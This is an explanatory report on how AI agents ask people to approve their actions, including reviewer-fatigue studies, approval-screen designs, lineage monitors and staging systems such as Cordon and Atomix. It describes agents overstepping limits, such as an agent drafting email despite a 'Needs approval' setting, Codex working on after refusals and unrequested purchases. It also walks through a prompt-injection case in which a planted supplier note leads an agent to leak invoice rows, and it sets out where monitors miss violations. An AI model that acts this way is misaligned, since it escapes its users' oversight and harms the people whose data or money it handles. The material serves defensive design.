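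Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This is the closest thing here to a measured fatigue curve, and it starts below the lowest point of Turan's, in which the reviewer is perfect at first and never falls below 20%.

Fatigue may not explain the entire fall. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had seen 50 prompts or how it chose the moment of the swap. If some testers reached 50 prompts sooner because they clicked through everything, they would have been careless from the start.

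The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own code. They had no customers or data to lose, and might reasonably have thought that nothing there could do much harm. Developers may be more careful with a database that their own company depends on. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual.

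Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the comparison in a product announcement to justify a new default. In the same post, it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment is still informative because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design flaws to explain, but an independent team should repeat it with people working on their own projects.

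Anthropic's data from real sessions are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

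The experiment also indicates how much a person adds after an automatic check. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. The classifier missed 116 in all, so people caught about 5% of what it missed. The earlier calculation for the address job assumed that a reviewer would catch half. At 5%, a pause before the $10,000 migration would prevent an average loss of only

$10,000 × 0.0034 × 0.05 = $1.70,

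which is less than the $5 it costs. A permission prompt that looks like all the others is therefore a poor safeguard for the migration. The personal review that Anthropic still advises for such changes has to be much more careful than the testers' was.

### Would fewer pauses get more attention?

If people tire of requests, it seems a harness should ask only at real stage boundaries, where they would then look more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, as does the shorter time per check in *When Should Users Check?*, since people found it easier to judge a few steps than a whole job. But neither study compared people who saw many requests with people who saw only the important ones.

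The closest experiment gives little encouragement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. The last group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

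| Who decided what to ask about | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the person saw everything | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The first two groups make the most useful comparison because both saw all seven unrequested actions. Those actions made up 39% of the requests in one group and 70% in the other. People refused them about six points less often in the group with fewer harmless requests, though that difference may be chance.

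The 66.8% is harder to compare because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see requests for it, so the figure leaves out the strictest people. Even counting automatic blocks, this group stopped only 97 of its 245 unrequested actions (39.6%), compared with 59.6% in the group that saw everything. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already waiting for an answer.

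Yan's experiment probably couldn't detect fatigue. It took about 11 minutes and included at most 18 requests, while Anthropic reports its low rate after 50. Nobody could lose real money, and a user might welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to confirm the flight. The groups also differed in more than the number of requests. The experiment does show that removing harmless requests doesn't automatically make people stricter about the rest.

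Attention may not be enough, either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed one. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors when the software showed them a long account of the agent's steps. Someone who reviews only one request a day could still approve the faulty migration if the request doesn't show what happens to the second line of an address.

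A better experiment would randomly assign developers to two groups and have them work on their own projects for several weeks. The agent would ask one group for approval before every action that changes something, and the other only at stage boundaries. Both groups would get the same requests at the boundaries, and the researchers would change the text of a few to describe a dangerous action that never runs. A third group could get as many requests as the second, but at random points, to show whether placement matters as well as number. With one planted request per person, the researchers would need about 185 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 13.6% to 25%. They should also count how often people refuse good actions, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

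Until someone runs it, the case for fewer requests rests mainly on the time they save and the risk that people will otherwise turn them all off. A company can cut requests for actions it can undo without losing a reliable safeguard, since people catch few mistakes there anyway. But it shouldn't assume that having fewer requests makes its reviewers better at judging the migration. It could find out by occasionally planting a harmless test request, as Anthropic did, and comparing how often reviewers catch it on quiet and busy days. If they catch fewer on busy days, the company could share the requests among more people or, as Yu and colleagues suggest, have a second person check some of the work whenever one reviewer has approved a long run of changes.

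## What an approval request must show

An action can look harmless in an approval request because the mistake behind it happened several steps earlier. In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer could check all three and still approve sending the raw rows to the auditor.

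A violation is local if a reviewer can recognize it from the proposed call and its arguments, as when an agent tries to send money to a prohibited account. It is cumulative if the call looks acceptable by itself and the reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the call with earlier steps. Highlighting the recipient helps a reviewer notice the prohibited account, but it doesn't help them catch the problem with report.csv, because the auditor is the right recipient.

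The address job could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the company lets only tested scripts run in production. The agent tests the conversion script, edits it, and then asks to run it, saying that all tests passed. The tests were run on the earlier version, but the script still has the same name, so a reviewer can't tell from the request that the new version is untested.

### Tracing a file back to its sources

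To show a reviewer where report.csv came from, the harness needs the file's lineage, the record of the earlier data and steps that produced it. The paper's design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, uses a recorder that the agent can't alter. The recorder logs the agent's calls, with their actual arguments and effects, rather than the agent's own account of its work.

Whenever the agent writes a file, the new file inherits the lineage of everything that went into it. For a file *z* written from inputs *x* and *y*,

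lineage(z) ⊇ lineage(x) ∪ lineage(y),

which means that the record for *z* contains at least everything in the records for *x* and *y*. If the agent copies the invoice rows through three intermediate files and renames the last one, the record still leads back to the rows.

The rule is deliberately cautious and counts an input even if the agent used none of its content. Ancestry alone isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because the file of totals that the user wants the auditor to have is also computed from the raw rows. The monitor must also check how the agent made the file, so the recorder stores each operation as well as the sources.

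Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record has a gap, for example because a tool the recorder doesn't cover wrote part of the file. Returning "allowed" in such cases would make the gap look like a clean result.

### Four things to put on the screen

The paper proposes four principles for an approval request. The request should quote the user's restriction word for word, because the reviewer may remember it only loosely by then. It should show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the recorder instead of the agent's description. It should give the combined consequence of the action and the steps that led to it in a single statement. Each claim in that statement should link to the recorded events behind it, with any gaps visible, so the reviewer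 can check it.

In the invoice example, the screen shows the user's instruction first, then the file's history and the details of the pending transfer. Just above the buttons, it states the consequence: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It adds that sending the attachment would transfer those contents to the auditor. The screen highlights the two events that support this, and the reviewer can open them. It doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

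A clear description of the action is not enough unless the reviewer can compare it with the original instruction. In Yan's experiment, every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 12 still let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which was not part of the assigned task. Some of them may have wanted it deleted. But reviewers who did not set the task can tell that nobody asked for an action only if they see the original instruction.

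### A test with 80 reviewers

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested these ideas on 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four kinds of approval request. Each person made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were legitimate. The other half broke the user's restrictions, some through the requested action alone and some through its combination with earlier actions.

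| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

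Giving people the evidence at all accounted for about three quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals. The consequence view contained the same facts as the log, so comparing the last two rows shows the effect of arranging them. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence view and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated effect was −7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the arrangement may have prevented many unsafe approvals or none.

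The evidence for a time saving is a little stronger. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less with the consequence view than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. Decisions with either view took about twice as long as with the short description, and people rated both views more demanding.

The consequence view made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with either view. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation, but have not yet tested either. If a file passed through four hands, it would be sensible for the request to show all four.

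These reviewers also refused more legitimate requests as they saw more evidence. That matters because violations in real work are much rarer than one in two. Suppose 2% of requests are bad, the error rate used earlier for the address job, and people behave as they did in the study. Out of 1,000 requests, reviewers with the short description would stop nine of the 20 bad ones and 82 of the 980 good ones. With the consequence view, they would stop 15 bad ones and 139 good ones. Catching six more bad requests is worth 57 more needless refusals for production migrations, but clearly not for file edits.

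People would probably be less careful, though, if nearly every request were safe. Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The ranking of the four requests may be more reliable than the percentages. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

### How often the monitor finds the violation

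All the consequence statements in that study were correct, but in a real system the monitor has to find the consequences itself. The researchers tested this separately, without human reviewers, by giving the monitor 120 points in simulated jobs where the next action would break a restriction. It detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 matching points where the next action was legitimate, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

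The monitor found 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It found fewer cumulative violations when the researchers removed parts of it: 48 without the links between files, 16 without any accumulated record of earlier steps, and 30 without the user's own restrictions. Removing the user's restrictions also tripled the number of false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for what the user wrote.

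The researchers then let the monitor block actions by itself, including those it marked "unknown". With an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, unsafe effects occurred in 52 of 120 attacked runs (43.3%) without the monitor and in 6 (5.0%) with it. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate jobs with the monitor, down from 104 without it. An agent running Qwen3-8B gave similar results. The baseline system approved every action, so the comparison doesn't show how much the monitor would add to a careful reviewer.

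It also depends on a complete record. When the researchers hid part of it, the monitor found only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" case reduced the share of legitimate jobs completed to 76.7%. A company whose agent uses many outside tools should expect similar gaps. The researchers suggest sending "unknown" cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing, which seems a better use of a reviewer than asking them to confirm what the monitor has already established.

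When the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer gets a confidently worded, well-organized statement that omits it. That statement could be more persuasive than a bare prompt. A proposed further study would test how many reviewers notice when statements are deliberately wrong.

### What developers look at

Many people read only part of a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, 31.8% check the named file, 25.2% look at the command or title, and 20.6% approve by default.

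Neither these shortcuts nor the usual reasons for looking more closely would help with report.csv. About three quarters of respondents take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% with requests they didn't expect, but the user expected the agent to send the auditor a file. More promisingly, 67.3% said they are less likely to grant a request that doesn't match the task, though they can only judge whether it matches if the request shows what the task was.

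Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 64 (61%) often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 65 of 97 (67%) do, and the difference may be due to chance.

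Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review requests more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

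Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands, changes to production configuration or databases, or access to secrets or sensitive data. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful developers may also be the ones who both inspect diffs and scrutinize approval requests. The researchers recommend that agents preview which files or resources an action will touch and what it will change, but leave it to future studies to test whether previews improve decisions.

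All these figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without a close look can be reasonable. Both samples were also made up of volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

The surveys suggest leaving the agent's reasoning out of the main request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or shorten their reading of it because of time, fatigue or too much information. Roitman recommends putting the reasoning in a panel that the reviewer can open. This keeps the request short, but the panel should be labeled as the agent's account and kept apart from the recorded evidence, because an agent misled by a supplier's note will repeat the error in its reasoning. The space is better used to state whether the action can be rolled back and how, as the practitioners' study recommends.

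### Four possible answers

The harness should let the reviewer approve the action, edit it, reject it with a reason, or ask for more evidence.

Approval at a stage boundary should cover one action, once. Many products also offer "always allow", which extends one decision to cases nobody has seen yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found a way to narrow permissions again in only two of 21 products. Even plainly worded settings can mislead. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from the prompt. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder after granting it, short of uninstalling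 the app. These products change quickly, so a company should repeat such tests on the version it uses.

In Roitman's version of editing, the reviewer can change the action's arguments before approving it. The edited action is a new one, so the harness should run its automatic checks again. Rechecking takes seconds when the reviewer has fixed a typo in the customer email, but if they have corrected a line of the migration script, nobody has tested the new version, however obvious the correction looks.

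A rejection needs a reason because the agent will usually look for another way to do the same thing. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. The study therefore recommends distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. An agent told only not to read a passwords file could still look for the password elsewhere, so a user who wants to prevent that needs to forbid any action that requires the password. For the migration, the reviewer might reject only this script or forbid the agent to delete the old column at all. The harness should store the broader refusal as a rule and check later actions against it, since the agent may otherwise forget it or interpret it too narrowly.

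If the reviewer asks for more evidence, the action stays on hold. That evidence should come from the recorder or a new test wherever possible, because asking the agent "Are you sure?" mostly produces another explanation.

An approval should become void if the action changes, since one altered argument could make the script run on production instead of the copy. In the invoice design, the gate ties each approval to the arguments the reviewer saw. Tying approval to the arguments isn't enough when a command depends on a file, as in the Makefile example, so the digital fingerprint that Bindschaedler and colleagues use should cover the script's contents as well as its name.

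### Who answers, and what silence means

Leaving approvals to individual habit gives very uneven protection. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked how independently developers let agents work on 11 kinds of task. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of task accounted for only 2.1%. The researchers recommend that teams agree in advance which actions may go ahead without approval, which need it, and who checks the effects.

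In the address job, a developer who knows the code could approve the merge, and someone responsible for customer communication could approve the email. The migration should go to the database administrator, who can read the script and restore the backup if the migration fails. The person who asked for the change knows what result they wanted, but may not know whether the backup works. If the company wants both the administrator and the requester to approve, it should ask each a separate question, because otherwise each may assume the other has checked. The agent's own account must not be able to record an approval for anyone.

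The request should also show what happens if nobody replies. Roitman recommends that the agent pause. After a deadline, the harness could pass the request to a named deputy or close it as refused, but it shouldn't treat silence as consent. Waiting can also do harm. If a bank's agent suspects that someone has stolen a card, an hour's delay may be worse than a mistaken block. The bank can authorize such blocks in advance, when someone has time to think about the limits.

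### Two requests for the same migration

A typical request for the production migration might look like this:

> Run migrate_addresses.py? This moves customer addresses to the new table. All tests passed and a backup is available.
>
> Allow once / Always allow / Deny

The request doesn't name the database or mention that the script deletes the old column, though every statement in it may be true and the administrator would probably approve it. The tests may have used an earlier version of the script, or only counted the addresses. The backup exists, but restoring it would erase recent orders. "Always allow" would cover any future run, whatever the script contained by then.

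A better request for the same action, with invented figures, could contain the following:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction | "Let customers store several addresses. Keep all the address details we have." |
| The action | Run migrate_addresses.py, version 7c41, on the production customer database with the administrator's account. Copy 10,000 addresses into a new table, then delete the old column. |
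| The consequence | 1,840 addresses have a second line now. After the migration, none would. |
| An example | Before: 12 Hill Road, Flat 4. After: 12 Hill Road. |
| The evidence | Results from running version 7c41 on a copy made at 13:00 today, with links to the script, the tests and the full comparison |
| Recovery | The administrator has restored the 13:00 backup on a test machine. Restoring it in production would erase all orders placed since 13:00, about 40 an hour. |
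| Not known | Twelve customers have changed their address since 13:00, and nobody has tested the new ones. |
| Who decides, and by when | The database administrator or her deputy, by 17:00. The approval is void if the script, the database or the account changes. Without an answer, the migration will not run. |
| Possible answers | Approve this run, edit, reject this script, forbid deleting the old column, or ask for more evidence |

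The missing flat numbers are now hard to overlook. If the team had foreseen this fault, a fixed rule would have stopped the migration before anyone had to read a request. The request has to help reviewers catch faults that nobody foresaw, so the comparison behind it should be general. A test only for missing postcodes, for example, would have found nothing. The comparison could instead count how many addresses have one, two or three lines before and after the migration, and show a few of the most unusual ones.

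The harness should fill in this request from its records, because an agent that believes its script is correct could write the short version in good faith.

The longer request takes more effort to prepare and read, and the evidence for it is indirect, since the study with 80 reviewers used office tasks and didn't include a database. Before relying on the longer request, a company could run a small test in which half of its engineers get the short request and half get the long one, without mentioning the flat numbers, and count how many in each group refuse. It should repeat the test with a correct migration to check whether the longer request makes engineers refuse that too.

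## Holding effects back and resuming safely

In the longer approval request, the database administrator has until 17:00 to answer. Until then, the migration must be ready to run, but without yet changing any customer's address, and the harness must store exactly what it is going to run. If the harness restarts in the meantime, it must not migrate the data twice or send anyone the same email again.

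### Preparing a change without releasing it

Staging means preparing an effect and holding it back until a checkpoint clears it. If the agent edits files, the harness can give it a private copy, so it can test its changes while everyone else still sees the old files. If the agent sends a message, the harness can queue it. Once the checkpoint clears the work, the harness copies the edits to the real files and sends the message. If the checkpoint rejects the work, the harness deletes the private copy and the queued message.

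The idea comes from databases, where a program can group several changes into a transaction and commit either all of them or none. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem adapted it to long jobs by proposing "sagas", in which each step commits separately and is paired with another step that compensates for it if the job fails.

A database can do some of the staging. *Beyond Approved Actions* presents EffectMatch, a system that runs a command inside an open transaction and compares the resulting changes with a list approved in advance. If a trigger adds an unapproved notification to the invoice update described earlier, EffectMatch cancels both changes before either becomes permanent. On 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct run and stopped every incorrect change that the researchers tested.

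Holding a transaction open suits a brief comparison, but not an approval that takes all afternoon. An open transaction can lock the rows it has changed, so customers might be unable to update their addresses until the administrator responds. For a long wait, the harness should keep the script and its test results, leave the production database alone, and open the transaction after the approval. It can then compare the addresses one last time before committing.

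### Cordon checks the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to everything an agent does in one task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal the key because the agent based it on the logs.

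Cordon works in three phases. While the agent prepares its work, Cordon intercepts each tool call. File edits go to a private copy, and later steps read from that copy so the agent can build on its own unfinished work. Messages go to an outbox, each with its recipients and an identifier. Cordon also records the lineage of every result, which links the message to the logs.

Next, Cordon validates the task. It looks at the edits, the queued messages and their lineage together, and compares them with what the user currently wants, what the agent may do and what the company's policy allows. The condition for going ahead is

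commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Here *T* is the task, *C* is the rules currently in force, *E* is the outgoing effects, and *W* and *D* are the files the agent has written and deleted. Cordon may commit only if the task obeys the rules, no outgoing effect has left, and every changed file can still be restored. Because *C* refers to the current rules, a permission the user withdrew during the task no longer counts.

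Finally, Cordon either commits by moving the edits into the real files and releasing the approved messages, or aborts and discards both. Before committing, it writes a list of everything it is about to do, in case it crashes partway. After a crash, it checks whether the staged files and their destinations still match that list. If they do, it finishes the commit; otherwise, it restores the old files. It doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

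Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one, a cleanup command deletes far more files than it should, and in another, a routine helper command changes a sensitive security setting. Without protection, the agent carried out the risky action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit, while adapted versions of existing defenses stopped 14, detected five only after commit and missed 26.

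The researchers built these workflows themselves around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the result shows that the design works as intended but not how often it would catch problems in other workflows. All 45 workflows were risky, so the test also doesn't measure how often Cordon would interrupt harmless work. On parts of two ordinary benchmarks, agents solved about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

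Stopping an action may also just mean asking someone to approve it. When the researchers had every request approved, the 45 workflows produced 45 approval requests, and the average time per workflow rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. A person would probably take more than six seconds to answer a request, as the 80 volunteers in the study of approval requests typically did.

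The private copy makes failed work easier to discard. In 15 trials with prepared failures, work could continue every time after Cordon discarded the agent's changes. After Git's ordinary reset, work could not continue in any of the trials, because the reset left behind new files that Git hadn't been tracking. When those files were deleted as well, work could continue in 12 of the 15.

### Atomix lets some actions run at once

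Holding back every effect can make a job impossible. An agent that plans a trip needs a real answer from the airline before it can choose a hotel, and a seat it doesn't reserve may be gone an hour later. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds back only some effects. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The reservations run at once, and Atomix records how to cancel each of them. Atomix queues the email and sends the agent only a notice that it is queued. If a later step fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and deletes the queued email.

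It sorts effects into three main classes:

| Effect class | When the tool runs | If the job commits | If the job aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost, such as a hotel reservation | At once | Atomix accepts the result as final | Atomix runs the cancellation |
| Bufferable, such as writing a local file | At commit | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible, such as an email | At commit | Atomix releases the email | Atomix deletes the email from the queue |

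These classes determine when a tool runs, whereas R0 to R4 determine whether to ask someone first, and a company may need both. If cancelling the hotel costs $80, Atomix would still book it immediately, so a company that wants to approve such fees needs a checkpoint before the booking. Outsiders can also see a reservation before the job commits, so another traveler may lose the last room to a booking that the agent cancels ten minutes later.

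An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so Atomix needs a signal that the job is complete. Once every tool call has finished or stopped, the harness seals the job so that nothing more can be added. If a tool reports another effect afterwards, Atomix aborts the whole job. Without the seal, Atomix might send the confirmation while the agent is still changing the hotel.

A sealed job may also have to wait for other agents. Atomix numbers the jobs in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each thing they might share, such as a customer's order. Job *T* can commit when

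frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T),

where *R(T)* contains everything the job has read or may change, and *e(T)* is its number. Suppose job 7 is changing the delivery address on an order, and job 8 wants to email the customer about the same order. The order's frontier stays at 7 until job 7 has finished, so job 8 has to wait. When the frontier reaches 8, Atomix checks whether the data that job 8 read has changed. If it has, job 8 starts again with the new address. Jobs that concern other orders don't have to wait.

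In tests with four agents sharing orders, Atomix let through no conflicting changes in 100 runs. Locking an order only during each call allowed about five conflicts per run, because another agent could change the order between the first agent's calls. Locking everything for the whole job prevented the conflicts but made agents wait, even when they were working on different orders.

### What the Atomix tests found

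Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery with GPT-4.1 on simulated retail tasks. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as losing the reply after the action had taken place. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished repairs.

Atomix achieved this in 17 of 30 runs (57%), while six alternatives succeeded in 0% to 7%. But restoring a saved state and resuming from there worked in 16 of 30 (53%), so for recovery alone the simpler method may be just as good. GPT-4.1 is also an old model and completed only six of ten tasks with Atomix even without faults, so some of the failures probably came from the model. Few real services fail 30% of the time, and the researchers present that rate as a stress test.

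The two methods differed more when the job included an email. The researchers created 500 cases in which the email should not go out because the job had failed or was no longer valid. Atomix released none of them, although with 500 trials the true rate could be as high as 0.74%. Replay from saved state released 200. A saga, which can only compensate for an action after it happens, released 400. All the methods sent the 500 emails that were supposed to go out.

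Two other methods also released no invalid emails after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool, about 30 lines for one method and 50 for the other. Atomix needed an average of 17 lines per tool. If a company only needs to hold back one kind of email, an ordinary queue may well be enough.

### What staging can't catch

Like any pause, Cordon and Atomix cover only the actions routed through them. Cordon blocks network access for typed commands by default, which closes one way around its outbox. If Cordon can't observe a tool's effects, it either rejects the tool or records that the tool went outside its control, but recording this can't recall a message the tool has already sent.

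Correct labels matter just as much. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified irreversible emails, Atomix released 300 of the 500 invalid ones. In another test, they listed too few of the resources a job used, and conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 trials. Listing too many resources caused no such errors, only more waiting. A team that is unsure which resources a tool uses should therefore list all those the tool might touch, just as the team would treat an unlabeled tool as irreversible.

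A correctly labeled email can still be wrong to send. Suppose the migration has deleted the flat numbers, but the agent's email assures customers that all their details are safe. If the email comes from the right account, goes to the right people and contains no secrets, Cordon has no rule against it, and Atomix doesn't check content at all. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 actions that were technically valid but wrong in substance, and none of them after the researchers added a task-specific check. For the customer email, that check still has to include a person who reads the text.

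Staging also can't guarantee that several irreversible effects will either all happen or not happen at all. If the mail service fails after sending 4,000 of 10,000 messages, Atomix can record which ones went out, but it can't unsend them.

### What to save before a long wait

According to Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a manual for the company's cloud platform, a workflow can wait for months or longer without keeping an agent running. One sample program waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense. If nobody answers in time, it stops with an error instead of treating silence as approval. Another sample program sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24.

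To resume a job after a wait, the harness must have saved enough of the job's state to continue from where it stopped. Microsoft's Agent Framework saves the state of every component, the messages waiting for the next round, any unanswered requests and the data that components share. A team that writes its own component must also write the code that saves and restores that component's data. Otherwise, the job may resume with some of its data missing.

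Even a feature designed for pausing may save very little. In Strands Agents, a software library for building agents, the pause marker records the agent's position in its loop but not the conversation, which the developer has to save separately. A job restored from the marker alone could continue at the right step but without the user's instruction to keep all the address details.

One of the library's two pause points comes after the model requests a tool but before the tool runs. This is the right point for a checkpoint because the harness can save the exact request and run it later. If the harness asks the model again instead, the model may write something slightly different from what the administrator approved.

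For the address job, the saved state should include:

- the pending command with its arguments, and the fingerprint of the script
- the user's instruction and the conversation so far
- the test results and the approval request, with any answer
- the queued emails and their recipients.

The harness needs to store this saved state safely. Microsoft offers storage in memory, on a local disk or in a cloud database. A restart erases anything held in memory, and a local disk is little help if another machine has to take over. Microsoft advises treating the storage as trusted, private infrastructure. Anyone who can edit a saved state might be able to replace the approved command with another.

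AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* recommends deleting old saved states automatically and suggests an expiry time for jobs that never finish, so that their saved states don't fill the storage. A job that has waited six weeks for an approval can look just like an abandoned one, so its saved state should expire well after the approval deadline.

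### Checking the facts again

Restoring a job exactly as it was can be a problem if the world has changed. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, someone approves an invoice payment, and the company then blocklists the vendor. The payment request hasn't changed, but the approval should no longer count. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) treats an earlier approval as one piece of evidence, which the harness can use only after confirming that it still applies.

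Cloudflare's expense program shows how easy this is to overlook. It validates the expense, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes the result of the original validation. That is fine for a short example, but a company that copies it should validate the expense again after the wait.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals go out of date in five simulated control systems. One was a wireless network that had to keep its packet loss, the share of data that never arrives, at or below 10%. They rejudged each action the controller proposed under the conditions eight steps later. The verdict changed, from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse, in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. In a separate set of runs, 3.4% to 24.7% of correctly approved actions were no longer acceptable after eight steps.

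A short time limit on approvals might not have helped much, since in two of the systems the verdict changed about as often after one step as after eight. Shraga and colleagues instead estimated how long each approval would last by dividing the distance from the limit by the recent speed of change. If packet loss is 6% and has been moving by one percentage point per step, an approval should last about

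(10 − 6) ÷ 1 = 4 steps.

Rejecting approvals that were too old by this measure reduced the share that had expired to between 0% and 1.8%. The estimate can still fail if conditions change suddenly. The machines were simulated and approval was automatic, so a company can't use these figures to predict how often an approval given on Friday will be wrong on Monday.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives test cases that a team could adapt for its own harness. An action on hold must have a condition that wakes it, a deadline, and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. If someone withdraws permission during the hold, the harness must refuse the action before sending anything. A new approval must send the action back through the checks before it runs. An agent that takes over the job after its predecessor has lost permission needs its own permission, even if it has a copy of the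 predecessor's saved state.

For the migration, the harness should confirm that the script, the database and the account are still the approved ones, and that the administrator's permission is still valid. It should also run the script on a fresh copy of the database. The approval should specify what has to remain true, for example that no address loses a line. It can't require the data to stay the same, because customers edit their addresses every day and the approval would never last long enough to use. The migration can go ahead if the 12 addresses that customers changed after the 13:00 copy meet the approval's conditions; otherwise the harness has to request approval again.

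A customer could still change an address in the seconds between the last test and the migration. AWS recommends conditional writes, which take effect only if the record is still in the expected state. For instance, the script could move an address only if it is still version 17. The database checks the version and makes the change in one operation, so the address can't change in between.

### How a restart repeats an action

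Restoring a saved state resets the harness's side of a job but doesn't undo what has happened elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a random reference number. The next step crashes, and the software restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

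An ordinary program would probably have sent the same request with the same reference, and the bank would have recognized it. A language model writes the request from scratch and may choose a different reference. In a test with Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, restoring the agent led to a duplicate in all 10 trials, compared with none in 10 trials without a restore. This was a small test with one model, but Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent products and found user reports of repeated emails in one and repeated charges in another. None of the 12 made sure that each action happened exactly once.

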